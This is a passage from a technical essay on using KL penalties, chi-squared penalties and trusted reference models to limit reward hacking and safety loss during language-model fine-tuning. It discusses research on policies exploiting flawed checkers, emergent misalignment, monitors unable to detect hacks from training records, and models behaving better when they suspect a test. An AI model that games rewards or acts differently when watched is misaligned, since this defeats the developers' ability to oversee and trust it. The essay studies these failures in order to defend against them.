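Replaying successes could make reward hacking worse if the checker is flawed. Suppose a policy passes one problem in 1 of 16 attempts and another in 15 of 16. Ignoring the adjustment for recent replays, the program draws the harder problem 15 times as often. If the one success on that problem came from exploiting the checker, the store contains only the exploit for it, and replay trains the policy to repeat the exploit more often. A KL penalty toward the original model would at least oppose that increase. Developers could reduce the risk by screening stored answers with a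 stricter check before replaying them.

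## Experiments on whether an anchor preserves safe behaviour

Most experiments on the KL penalty measure reward, accuracy or forgetting. Fewer test whether a model kept close to a well-behaved checkpoint during training continues to behave well. If it does, the penalty may have protected the model, or the reward may never have favored bad behavior. Telling these apart requires a comparison with an unpenalized run, which not every study includes.

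### Overoptimizing a learned reward

The oldest measurements concern answer quality rather than safety. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then trained policies against the proxies. The policies started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example responses, and KL divergence was measured from these SFT models.

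As a policy moved away from its SFT model, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

R = d(a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value at log d = a/b, where d is e times as large. A policy that drifts to about 7.4 times the best KL divergence has therefore lost everything it gained.

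Gao's team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with several strengths of KL penalty (β). At any given divergence, the gold score was the same for every β. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, which the team compares to early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team warns that these results may be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's built-in limit on drift from the sampling policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they couldn't explain why.

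*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid overoptimization.

How far a policy can usefully drift depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with Qwen3 models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

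√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more drift brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6, and doubling the data would justify only 0.7 nats more.

These numbers don't transfer directly to reinforcement learning. Aouad's team optimized by choosing the best of N samples or by reweighting responses, and Gao's team had found that reinforcement learning drifts much further for the same gain. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports experiments without a KL penalty in which the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats with PPO and 39 with GRPO. A developer setting a KL limit has to find the peak for each method and reward model.

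In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tried six values of the KL penalty coefficient β, from 0 to 0.2, while training Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts. They used the SFT model as the reference and a larger reward model as the judge. A stronger penalty kept the policy closer to the SFT model but also limited exploration, and therefore how much the policy could improve. At β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. They selected β = 0.01 for its final win rate. At that value, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7 to 55.8 percent, then fell to 21.0 percent by the end of training.

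Better tuning might have prevented much of that fall. The sweep included no values between 0.01 and 0.1, where Ackermann's fixed-reference runs on a similar task had ended far higher. But even with tuning, a policy can end up worse than the model it is anchored to. On the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, the win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy fell from 37.8 percent to 26.9 percent during training, although the team had tuned β for this model.

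Ono's team proposes a method that gives less weight to a response if a small change in the reward model would reverse whether training encourages it. This reweighting changes the direction in which the policy moves, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, the method raised Pythia 1B's final win rate to 60.0 percent. At β = 0.001, training with the method collapsed too, so it works best as a supplement to the penalty.

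A penalty can also preserve the reference's bad behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training with a checker that accepts some hacks along with correct answers. In one setting, training made hacks about 10 percentage points rarer among accepted answers than they were under the base model. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. In other settings, training made hacks up to 66 points more common, so keeping the model closer to the base model's mix of answers would help.

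### Harmful answers after training on verifiable rewards

Low-quality summaries and harmful answers are different failures, and a penalty that does little for one might still prevent the other. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied the second problem in models trained on mathematics and code. They began with the exact optimum of KL-regularized training. Let s(y) be the probability that a response y counts as safe, and let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). The optimal policy's average safety is E_ref[s w]/E_ref[w], and subtracting the reference's average gives

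E_π[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov_ref(s, w)/E_ref[w].

If safety and reward are independent under the reference, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Cho and colleagues bound the worst-case change by the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average density ratio of the policy to the reference over the policy's own responses, minus 1.

The worst-case bound is weak at the values of β they used. They trained their seven-billion-parameter models with β = 0.0001, at which the optimal policy is practically the reference conditioned on a correct answer. So if the reference is correct with probability p, the bound is √(1/p − 1). This allows safety to fall by 50 percentage points at p = 0.8, and allows any change at p = 0.5 or below.

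The theorem also covers only the training prompts. Cho's team trained on mathematics problems and tested on harmful requests, so the experiments provide evidence about behaviour on prompts the theorem doesn't cover.

The team compared fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models, some from other developers, with the checkpoints they were trained from on five sets of harmful prompts. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, but the changes differed greatly between models. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails.

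| Starting model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1 | 28.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 62.6 | 52.6 and 38.0 (two algorithms) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.3 | 17.1 (mathematics), 14.9 (code) | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9 | 15.7 | 27.5 and 50.3 (two datasets) |

Most of the improvement came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most of these requests harmfully before training. The safest starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, became worse on this set by 5.8 points, about four times the standard error, although its results on the other four sets hardly changed. An average over all the models is therefore weak evidence about whether training preserves a safe checkpoint's behavior.

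The KL penalty probably explains little of the difference between the two kinds of training. With β this small, the penalty should have almost no effect, though the study has no run with β = 0 to test this. More likely, safety mostly survived because rewarding correct solutions to equations doesn't encourage the model to answer harmful requests. Learning from its own samples may also have kept the model near its starting point, as in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. The supervised models differed in both training data and method, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

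### Penalties and data against emergent misalignment

A harder test is to train a safe model on data that pushes it toward harm. In emergent misalignment, the effects of training on a narrow harmful task spread to the model's general behavior. A model that learns to write code with hidden security flaws, for example, may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several defenses on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful examples from one of four domains. One defense added a penalty to the loss equal to 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original instruct model, measured on the harmful training examples. Another mixed in ordinary instruction data amounting to 5 percent of the training set.

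For a third defense, the team selected the 5 percent more carefully. They looked for question-answer pairs that models that had been deliberately misaligned predicted much worse than the aligned model did, then removed refusals because these had made the trained model less coherent. The table shows how often, in percent, the 7B model gave coherent but misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The original model's rate was 0.08 percent.

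| Harmful training data | No defense | KL penalty | Ordinary data | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The comparison with an undefended model shows that the penalty itself preserved safety here. It removed 90 to 92 percent of the general misalignment in every domain, even though it was never applied to the general questions. The 32B model showed a similar pattern. The penalty also kept answers coherent much better than the data defenses did. These are single runs, but an effect this large in four domains is unlikely to be due to chance.

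The penalty probably worked because it applied to the same examples that pushed the model toward harmful answers. To fit the bad medical advice, the model had to move away from its original answers to those medical questions, and the penalty opposed that movement. Harmful answers within the training domain also became 31 to 62 percent less common. A penalty on mathematics problems does not directly oppose harmful behavior that enters training some other way.

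Even so, the penalized models gave misaligned answers to general questions about 5 to 28 times as often as the original model.

The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on algebra problems in which the arithmetic symbols had swapped meanings. Accuracy on the three swapped versions was 30 to 38 percent without the penalty and at most 1 percent with it. The penalty didn't hurt performance on the same problems with normal symbols, and it raised the score on questions in Faroese, a language rarely included in training data, from 41.6 to 44.6 percent. How much the penalty hinders learning therefore depends on how much the new task contradicts what the model already does.

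Selected data did not have this drawback on the algebra problems, and on average it removed more of the general misalignment than the KL penalty did. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) reports a similar result for ordinary abilities, where KL coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 only partly reduced forgetting, and averaging the weights of the models before and after training gave a better trade-off.

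There is no strong evidence that either defense prevents misalignment in reinforcement learning. Kaczér's team trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school mathematics with GRPO. Accuracy rose from 66.3 percent to 90.7 percent with neither defense, 87.7 percent with a KL penalty (β = 0.1) and 93.7 percent with batches of ordinary instruction data added at 20 percent. The reward wasn't harmful, so the experiment shows how the defenses affected accuracy but not whether they prevent misalignment.

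The protection may also be lost if training continues without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues cite 2026 work by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a small amount of further training without the penalty brought it back. A developer who removes the reference model in a later stage could therefore lose the safe behaviour that an earlier stage preserved.

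The results of experiments on emergent misalignment can also depend on accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Researchers who mix safe data into training should control for response length before attributing an effect to the content of the examples.

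### Safety loss from harmless reasoning data

Supervised training on harmless data can weaken safety too. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 10,000 worked examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. After this training, the three-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20.3 percent of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0 percent, and the seven-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25.3 percent, up from 13.3 percent.

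This doesn't happen with every model. Zhu and colleagues looked for runs in which safety fell while reasoning stayed the same or improved. They found none with Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B or a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they ran twice. Together with the results of Cho's team, this suggests that harmless training data doesn't guarantee safety, but that the size of the loss varies greatly with the model and data.

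Using the affected models' internal activations, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98 percent accuracy, but the connection between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it had changed. Zhu's team estimated the direction in activation space that separates refusal from compliance, then penalized movement along that direction during fine-tuning. This restored safety in the two affected models and preserved their scores on reasoning benchmarks.

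This method measures movement from the starting model's activations and doesn't use a reference policy. It is a narrower anchor that leaves most of the network free to change. But when the penalty covered too few layers, movement along the safety direction increased in the others, and the team had to extend the penalty to more of them.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) repairs a reasoning model's lost safety by fine-tuning it on text it generated itself. A frozen copy of the model answers harmless prompts normally and is instructed to refuse harmful ones. A separate safety classifier removes unsafe answers before the fine-tuning.

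In the theory behind this method, the always-safe policy closest to an unsafe reference is the reference conditioned on safety. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem gives the same result for success. If the reference answers a prompt harmfully 68 percent of the time, the safe policy's KL divergence from it on that prompt is about 1.1 nats. An ordinary KL penalty toward this reference would therefore discourage the repair, even though the reference can already produce every response the repaired model needs.

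The results for Qwen3-1.7B show how much the source of safe examples can matter. Lee and colleagues' method lowered the rate of harmful answers on StrongReject, a test built from harmful requests, from 36.1 to 9.6 percent, while average reasoning accuracy changed only from 64.9 to 64.4 percent. Training on SafeChain, whose examples come from a larger model, raised the harmful rate to 57.5 percent and lowered reasoning accuracy to 60.9 percent. Training on direct refusals lowered the harmful rate to 5.8 percent, but the model then refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in another test, compared with 2.0 percent under Lee and colleagues' method.

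After the repair, the model still gave harmful answers 28.7 percent of the time on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, down from 52.7 percent. The frozen copy provided safe examples mainly because the refusal instruction brought out behavior that the model rarely showed by default. The prompt can matter as much as the checkpoint, as with Lin and colleagues' prompted pretrained models. Lee's team didn't test whether the instructed model would also work as the reference in a KL penalty.

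### Lost safety at a small divergence

Gao's team noted that a well-targeted change could greatly alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. Applying the inequality for auditing a KL log to the harmful-answer rates above gives the smallest average divergence that could produce each increase. The minimum is 0.016 nats for the increase from 9.9 to 15.7 percent in Cho's largest model, and 0.05 nats for the increase from 13.3 to 25.3 percent in Zhu's larger affected model. At the β of 0.001 used in Cho's run, the penalty for 0.016 nats would be only 0.000016. Divergences this small would not stand out in a log that also includes the much larger changes that come with learning to reason.

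The actual divergences were probably higher, because the wording of answers changes along with the decision to comply. The main results of both studies compare harmful answers before and after training but don't match them to measured divergences. They show that safety can decline after apparently harmless training and that such a decline could fit within a very small KL budget. Showing this directly would require measuring both the change in harmful answers and the KL divergence on the same harmful prompts.

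### Changing only the reference

None of these experiments changes only the reference and measures safety. Cho's runs began from pretrained, mathematics-trained and instruction-tuned models, but the starting policy changed along with the reference. Kaczér's team compared training with a penalty toward a safe model to training without a penalty, not to training with a penalty toward a different model. Among the studies of usefulness, Liu, Liu and Cohan replaced the reference while keeping the policy fixed, and Ackermann's team compared fixed references with resets. Both studies measured answer quality, not safety.

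A suitable experiment would start every run from the same SFT model, with the same prompts and a reward that has a known flaw. The reference would be the pretrained model, the SFT model, a safety-tuned model or a periodically reset copy of the policy, and one run would have no KL penalty. The researchers would then count harmful answers on the training prompts and on prompts unlike them.

The experiments would also need to compare several values of β. With a single shared value, one reference could look safer only because it allowed less learning, so the comparison should be between policies that have gained the same amount of true reward. If β were as small as in Cho's seven-billion-parameter runs, all the references might give similar results because the penalty was too weak to matter.

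## Which reference could carry the trust that quantilization assumes

A quantilizer's guarantee requires a base distribution whose average harm is already low. KL penalties, averaged references and resets only affect how far a policy moves from whichever model serves as the reference, so they can't provide that low average harm. To judge a candidate reference, a developer has to know how low its failure rate must be, on which prompts, and how to measure it.

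### The requirement

Let c be a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the reference's average cost on the prompts that the finished system will face. If training makes no response more than M times as likely as it was under the reference, the finished policy's average cost is at most Mε. To keep this below a tolerated level r, the reference has to satisfy

ε ≤ r/M.

Demski and Garrabrant give the same relation for quantilizers and ask where trusted distributions come from, how to estimate their average error, and how to choose r. They also say that accepting a higher r is tempting because it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

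The bound on failures depends on the prompts as well as the responses. Suppose a model fails only when it controls a payment system. If such prompts make up 0.01 percent of test prompts but 1 percent of real use, the failure rate in real use is 100 times the measured rate, even before further training. This factor multiplies M. If the tests omit such prompts, they provide no bound on the failure rate in real use.

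Limiting KL divergence is a poor substitute for capping the density ratio. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies idealized training that starts from the reference and uses a pass-or-fail reward. It shows that the divergence K never exceeds (1 − starting pass rate)/β, and that the probability of a hack, meaning a wrong answer that the checker accepts, changes by at most √(K/2). With a starting pass rate of 50 percent and β = 0.1, K can reach 5 nats and the second bound is 1.58, which rules nothing out. Reducing that bound to one percentage point would take a β of 2,500, at which the policy would learn almost nothing. At the exact optimum, however, a β of 0.145 caps the density ratio at about 1,000. Moya and colleagues also note that staying close to the reference keeps hacking rare only if the reference rarely hacks.

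### Inherited and renewed trust

Trust in a finished policy can come from an earlier model or from tests of the policy itself. Trust inherited from an earlier model shrinks during training because the density ratios of successive stages multiply. A developer can evaluate the current policy and treat it as the new reference, which resets M, the bound on the density ratio, to 1. The case for trusting the policy then depends on that evaluation instead of the earlier model's record.

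Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, turn inherited trust into a practical method. They start with a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, and deploy a compromise between them:

π_M(y|x) ∝ min(π(y|x), M π₀(y|x)).

The method chooses M using responses the safe policy has already given and a record of which ones broke a rule. It estimates the compromise's failure rate by weighting each response by how much likelier it is under the compromise than under the safe policy. It then raises M from its smallest value as long as this estimate, plus an allowance for the next, unseen response, stays within the tolerated risk. The cap applies when the system samples a response, so it requires no retraining.

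In one experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for a synthetic version of a biomolecular design problem. More than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the feasibility rule without the cap, which let the developer control that share. The cap also slightly improved the search at tolerances above 60 percent, but a tolerance that high is acceptable only when failures are wasted proposals rather than disasters. The guarantee holds on average over prompts and requires a stable prompt distribution. It also requires a safe policy, which according to Prinster and colleagues can be any previous deployment whose risk is within the tolerance, but the developer still has to establish that it is.

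Ordinary training passes on a reference's properties less reliably. At the exact optimum of KL-regularized training, hacks make up the same share of accepted answers to each prompt as under the reference. *Wrong the Same Way* tests this prediction by training a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, each with one wrong answer that the checker accepts. Hacks started at 12.8 percent of accepted answers. Their share fell to 2.5 percent when the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem. When it was the same for all problems, their share averaged 16.0 percent across ten runs, which ranged from 2 to 56 percent.

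When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems on which the checker accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered. The effect therefore came from shared weights, which let rewards on one problem change the answers to others. Even if the reference rarely hacks on one kind of prompt, the trained model may hack often there, because the result also depends on what the checker accepts on other prompts.

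### What the evidence costs

Suppose a developer tolerates failures in 1 percent of responses and training can make a response up to 1,000 times as likely. The reference's failure rate then has to be at most 0.01/1,000, or 10^−5. If the rate were exactly 10^−5, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be (1 − 10^−5)^n, which falls to 5 percent at

n ≈ log 20 / 10^−5 ≈ 300,000.

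Showing with 95 percent confidence that the reference is good enough therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 474,000 trials. Even a reference with a true failure rate of one in a million would have a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials.

The table shows how the cost grows with M for the same 1 percent tolerance. The last two rows use the caps at the exact optimum for rewards between 0 and 1.

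| Largest density ratio M | Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 22,000 (β = 0.1) | 1 in 2.2 million | 6.6 million |
| 485 million (β = 0.05) | 1 in 49 billion | 145 billion |

The method of Prinster and colleagues also requires a large sample from the safe policy. With M = 1,000 and a tolerance of 1 percent, the allowance for the next response alone requires roughly 100,000 failure-free responses.

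If a trial were equally informative for either model, the developer should test the finished policy, which would take 300 trials instead of the 300,000 needed for the reference. Inheriting trust from the reference is worthwhile only if the evidence about the reference is better or already exists. For example, people may have used the reference for a year, or tested it before models could recognize tests.

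One weakness of testing the finished policy is that a developer can test several and keep one that passes. A policy that fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. Prinster and colleagues warn that choosing the most optimized policy that still looks safe favors policies whose risk the test underestimates.

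Testers also have to recognize failures. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't reveal hacks, even if it includes every prompt, response, checker result and model probability. The record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so a monitor that uses only the record would raise an alarm equally often with or without hacks. A correction based only on the record also can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers, because swapping the labels "correct" and "hack" would leave the record unchanged.

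Auditing whether accepted answers are correct provides the missing information. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some responses reversed the fall. To estimate how training affects hacks, the method gives more weight to hacks that were less likely to be audited. But the estimate leaves out hacks in any kind of response that auditors never check.

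A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that this model more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict. If a model recognized nine out of ten tests and always behaved well in those, only 30,000 of 300,000 trials would be informative.

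More trials of the same kind won't reveal failures in situations that the tests don't cover. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". A good score on prompts like those used in safety training is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave on unfamiliar ones.

### Five candidates

The pretrained model's one advantage is that no reward has yet trained it to exploit a checker. But its failure rate isn't low, since its training text includes abuse and deception. The density ratios between it and an assistant are also enormous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* presents a hopeful case for using pretrained models safely, but says that knowing only that a model learned to predict isn't enough to use it safely for anything, because its behavior on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary.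 Even a perfect predictor is only as trustworthy as what it predicts. The main danger the paper describes is that the model may predict the output of a malign AI, and an AI agent's working context could prompt such a prediction.

The SFT model is a better candidate. It already answers like an assistant, so M can be smaller, and developers can test it on realistic prompts. People can also read its fine-tuning examples, although these cover only a small part of what users will ask.

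A safety-tuned model probably has the lowest measured failure rate, but its test results are also the most likely to be too optimistic, because it is usually trained and tested on similar prompts. Using it as the reference can limit the harm from later training, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed, but it also makes the model's remaining failures harder to remove. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that adding a KL penalty forces a trade-off between return and the probability of bad outputs.

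The last deployed model comes closest to meeting the requirement. Its record comes from real users' prompts, in situations that mostly don't look like tests, and a random sample of 300,000 responses would be a tiny fraction of a popular assistant's output. Reviewers still have to find the failures, including harms that users don't notice. The record also covers the whole deployed system, including its filters and monitors, while a KL penalty would use only the model. If the next model has new tools or permissions, it will receive prompts that the old one never did.

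If the next model comes from a new pretraining run, it doesn't start as a copy of the deployed model, so nothing initially limits the density ratios between them. The developer would have to bring the new model close to the deployed one before any trust could carry over.

Trust in the first model extends to a moving reference only while the product of the density ratios stays small. In the tests by Ackermann and colleagues, resets sometimes improved answer quality, but that improvement isn't evidence about how often each new reference fails. Suppose training has ten stages, none of which more than doubles any response's probability. Relying on the first model would take about 307,000 failure-free trials, while relying on the last reference would take 600. Tests at the earlier resets wouldn't tighten the final bound, but they could catch a problem before the next stage amplified it.

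New tests also become necessary when a policy helps build its successor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization in the agents it builds.

### Imitating trustworthy people

Developers may still need much of this testing even if they train the reference to imitate people they trust. Cohen and colleagues argue that such imitation fails in unfamiliar situations, even with an ideal learner. Their ideal learner is a Bayesian predictor that assigns weight to every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behavior, with more weight on shorter programs.

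For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, a second program can make identical predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predict actions that nearly maximize the agent's reward. The second program needs only Δ extra bits, which cover a description of the event, the reward and the level of performance to reach, plus a small constant. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first program's. Since the event has never happened, no past observation favors one program over the other.

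When the event occurs, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least 2^−Δ, even if the demonstrators would never act that way. If an agent switches to this behavior, its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its lifetime is at most Δ bits, or about 14 nats if Δ is 20. More demonstrations help only by making unprecedented events harder to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that remains unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

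ε is higher than the requirement allows in exactly the situations where the demonstrations give no guidance. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would still be fairly safe at Δ = 20, because it could raise the probability of reward-seeking behavior from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. But nobody knows the corresponding value of Δ for a neural network.

They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open pretrained model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference for the teacher. The agent had a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference over the whole conversation, instead of a penalty.

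The agents learned to say nothing, and the student then tended to give empty replies too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 preferred conversations with Mixtral as the teacher to those with the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time, and to those with the 20-nat agent 89 percent. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, so the average divergence per token was a misleading measure of how much behavior had changed.

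Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The theorem's worrying conclusion also depends on reward-maximizing policies usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't test. The theorem assumes an idealized learner that no developer can build.

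They propose a more cautious imitator that keeps every explanation that remains plausible given the demonstrations and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those explanations assigns. If three plausible explanations give an action probabilities of 30, 20 and 0 percent, the imitator gives it zero. These minimum probabilities may add up to less than 100 percent, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

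As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do, so a cap relative to the imitator is also a cap relative to them. In theory, requests for help become rare over time. The proposal addresses the right problem, but no one has a practical way to compute the imitator, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble of models where a catastrophe is possible.

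### Small steps, sentences and plans

Some people on AI safety forums argue that the field adopted quantilization by accident. Developers added the KL penalty to keep the text coherent, and it also happened to limit optimization away from a reasonably safe pretrained model. On this view, staged training can lose this benefit because each stage may penalize drift only from the previous one. The product rule supports the point about stages. The claim about the original benefit is weaker, since developers mostly used SFT models as references, and many values of β were too small to provide a useful cap.

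A more hopeful view is that the small steps of modern training make extreme solutions less likely. In an old thought experiment, a machine has to get someone out of a burning building and does so by blowing it up. Current methods limit each change to the policy and reinforce actions it has already tried, so a model that earned reward by leading people out through the door would be unlikely to choose the explosion unless similar actions had succeeded before.

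This is a reason to expect fewer surprises, and it fits the finding that on-policy training tends to stay near its starting point. But the argument weakens as the policy tries more actions. In ten million samples, a one-in-a-million action should appear about ten times, and if it earns a high reward, small steps are enough to make it common.

Skeptics reply that the KL penalty governs sentences more than plans, so it prevents gibberish but still allows elegant paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. A penalty over the whole response does cover plans, because an unusual plan leads to unusual tokens, but the divergence from choosing a plan can be small compared with that from ordinary changes in style. Adopting a plan that the reference would choose once in 1,000 tries adds 6.9 nats, while a slight change of style that adds 0.02 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. The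 silent teacher exploited the same asymmetry, since starting to be silent incurred a large KL penalty but continuing added little to it.

The problem is worse when actions have lasting consequences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the trusted one in each dose and still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in actions prevented the worst outcomes but didn't improve on the trusted policy. Penalizing differences in patients' states and the actions together reduced the loss by about a third compared with the trusted policy.

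The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the reply is its only action. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where a small change in one action can alter everything that follows. This supports the skeptics' point for the systems where plans matter most.

Some alignment researchers think that staying close to an earlier model is only a stopgap. They would rather improve the reward until it captures what people want, and use the penalty to slow the policy down in the meantime. Others doubt that feedback on difficult tasks will ever be that good, and see staying close to existing data as an important protection. The result of Moya and colleagues is a reason for some caution, because we can't tell from a reward's own record where the reward is wrong.

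### Stricter penalties

Another response is to keep the reference and replace KL divergence with the stricter chi-squared divergence (χ²). Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on it. Let ρ be the correlation between the measured and true rewards under the reference. Measuring each reward in its own standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)) / ρ.

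A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives every response it can produce a density ratio of 100, so χ² is 99. If the measured reward is normally distributed, the top 1 percent averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The formula then guarantees an improvement in true reward only if ρ is above about 0.96. At ρ = 0.8, it doesn't rule out a large loss.

Rare disasters also make ρ hard to estimate. Suppose ρ is 0.99 for ordinary responses, but one response in a million causes a loss of 1,000 standard deviations that the measured reward misses. The true correlation is then only 0.70, but a sample of 100,000 responses has a 90 percent chance of containing no disasters. Even with a stricter penalty, the developer still needs to know how often the reference does something terrible.

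In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, switching from KL to chi-squared mattered less than penalizing states rather than only actions. With a language model, the average true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference and 9.16 for a policy trained with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is well within the variation between runs, although the chi-squared results varied less.

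The theoretical advantage is much larger. Huang and colleagues, in their work on chi-squared penalties, combine the two divergences and obtain a method that differs from DPO in a single line. It adds the density ratio itself to the log ratio in DPO's implicit reward, so at the optimum

r(y) = β(ratio + log ratio) + constant.

The responses with the lowest reward have a ratio of at most 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response therefore satisfies

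ratio + log ratio ≤ 1 + 1/β.

At β = 0.1, this caps the ratio at about 8.8, compared with 22,000 for the KL penalty. Even at β = 0.001, the cap is about 994, while with the KL penalty it is e^1000. With β = 0.1 and a tolerated failure rate of 1 percent, the reference would need about 2,600 failure-free trials instead of 6.6 million.

As with KL, this cap applies only to the exact optimum. The guarantee Huang and colleagues prove for their method also assumes that people's preferences come from a single reward function. They prove that no method can match this guarantee for more general preferences. A stricter divergence doesn't solve Cohen's problem with imitators either. The imitator already gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least 2^−Δ, which also bounds the density ratio, so a chi-squared penalty can permit the switch if Δ is small.

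A tight cap also restricts harmless changes. In the earlier example, a few shifted words made a 200-token answer 5 × 10^17 times as likely under the tuned model as under the pretrained model. A policy with a cap of 8.8 relative to the pretrained model would almost never give that answer. Stricter penalties are therefore practical only with a reference that already writes much like the finished assistant, such as a well-tested SFT model or the last deployed model.
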